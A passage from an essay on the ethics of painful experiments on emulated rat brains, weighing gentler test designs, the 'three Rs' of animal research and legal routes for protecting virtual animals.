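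The test's harm and benefit are both multiplied by p, the probability that emulations feel anything, so p cancels when the two are compared. If emulations feel nothing, the test neither hurts nor protects any of them. The comparison therefore depends on how many animals the result would help and whether anyone would act on it.

The calculation leaves out the living rat, which we have much stronger reason to think feels pain. It also leaves out any medical knowledge gained, which would be valuable even if emulations felt nothing. And not everyone accepts that sparing many animals pain can justify hurting a few. Sandberg's principle does not settle this, because people also disagree about painful experiments on living rats. It does suggest an upper limit, which IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) frames as a question: if an experiment is too painful for a living animal,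 could it also be too painful for an emulation?

Researchers could run several milder tests first. For example, they could connect the virtual body to only the simulated spinal cord and check that an inflamed paw sends the right signals. Without a forebrain, the simulation probably wouldn't feel any pain. The test would check the nociceptors and the first stage of the pathway, but not whether pain reduces digging.

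Researchers could use simulated drugs to test whether an emulation's brain chemistry affects its digging. Zhang and colleagues found that higher doses of the sedative diazepam reduced burrowing in rats with painful conditions, and opioids reduce it even in healthy rats. If a simulated opioid had no effect on a healthy emulation, the model might also lack the chemistry through which pain reduces the urge to dig. Neither this test nor one with a grid floor would show whether a sore paw reduced digging.

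Researchers could test the link between pain and digging without causing a new injury by relieving pain that already exists. Suppose an old rat with arthritis digs more on days when it receives a painkiller. Researchers could scan that rat and start the emulation with signals from its sore joints blocked. After recording how much the emulation digs, they would restore the signals for a short session and see whether digging fell by about as much as it does when the living rat goes without the painkiller. The emulation might still suffer during that session.

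If researchers still needed to inflict pain, they could start with the weakest stimulus that reduces digging in living rats and stop as soon as the result was clear. Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research to digital minds: replacement (avoiding the use of animals), reduction (using fewer) and refinement (causing less suffering). Testing the spinal cord alone would be replacement, running more healthy copies and fewer in pain would be reduction, and using weak, brief stimuli would be refinement.

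It is less clear who would enforce such limits. Bostrom notes that in the United Kingdom every experiment on living vertebrates needs a licence, and the application must weigh harms against benefits. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the United States' Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice used most in research, so extending it to emulations might not protect virtual ones. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of any damages, which would reward them for monitoring the emulations' treatment. Chomanski concedes that this would also give them a financial interest in the abuse taking place. They would need evidence that an emulation had suffered, and a record of its burrowing would rarely be enough on its own.
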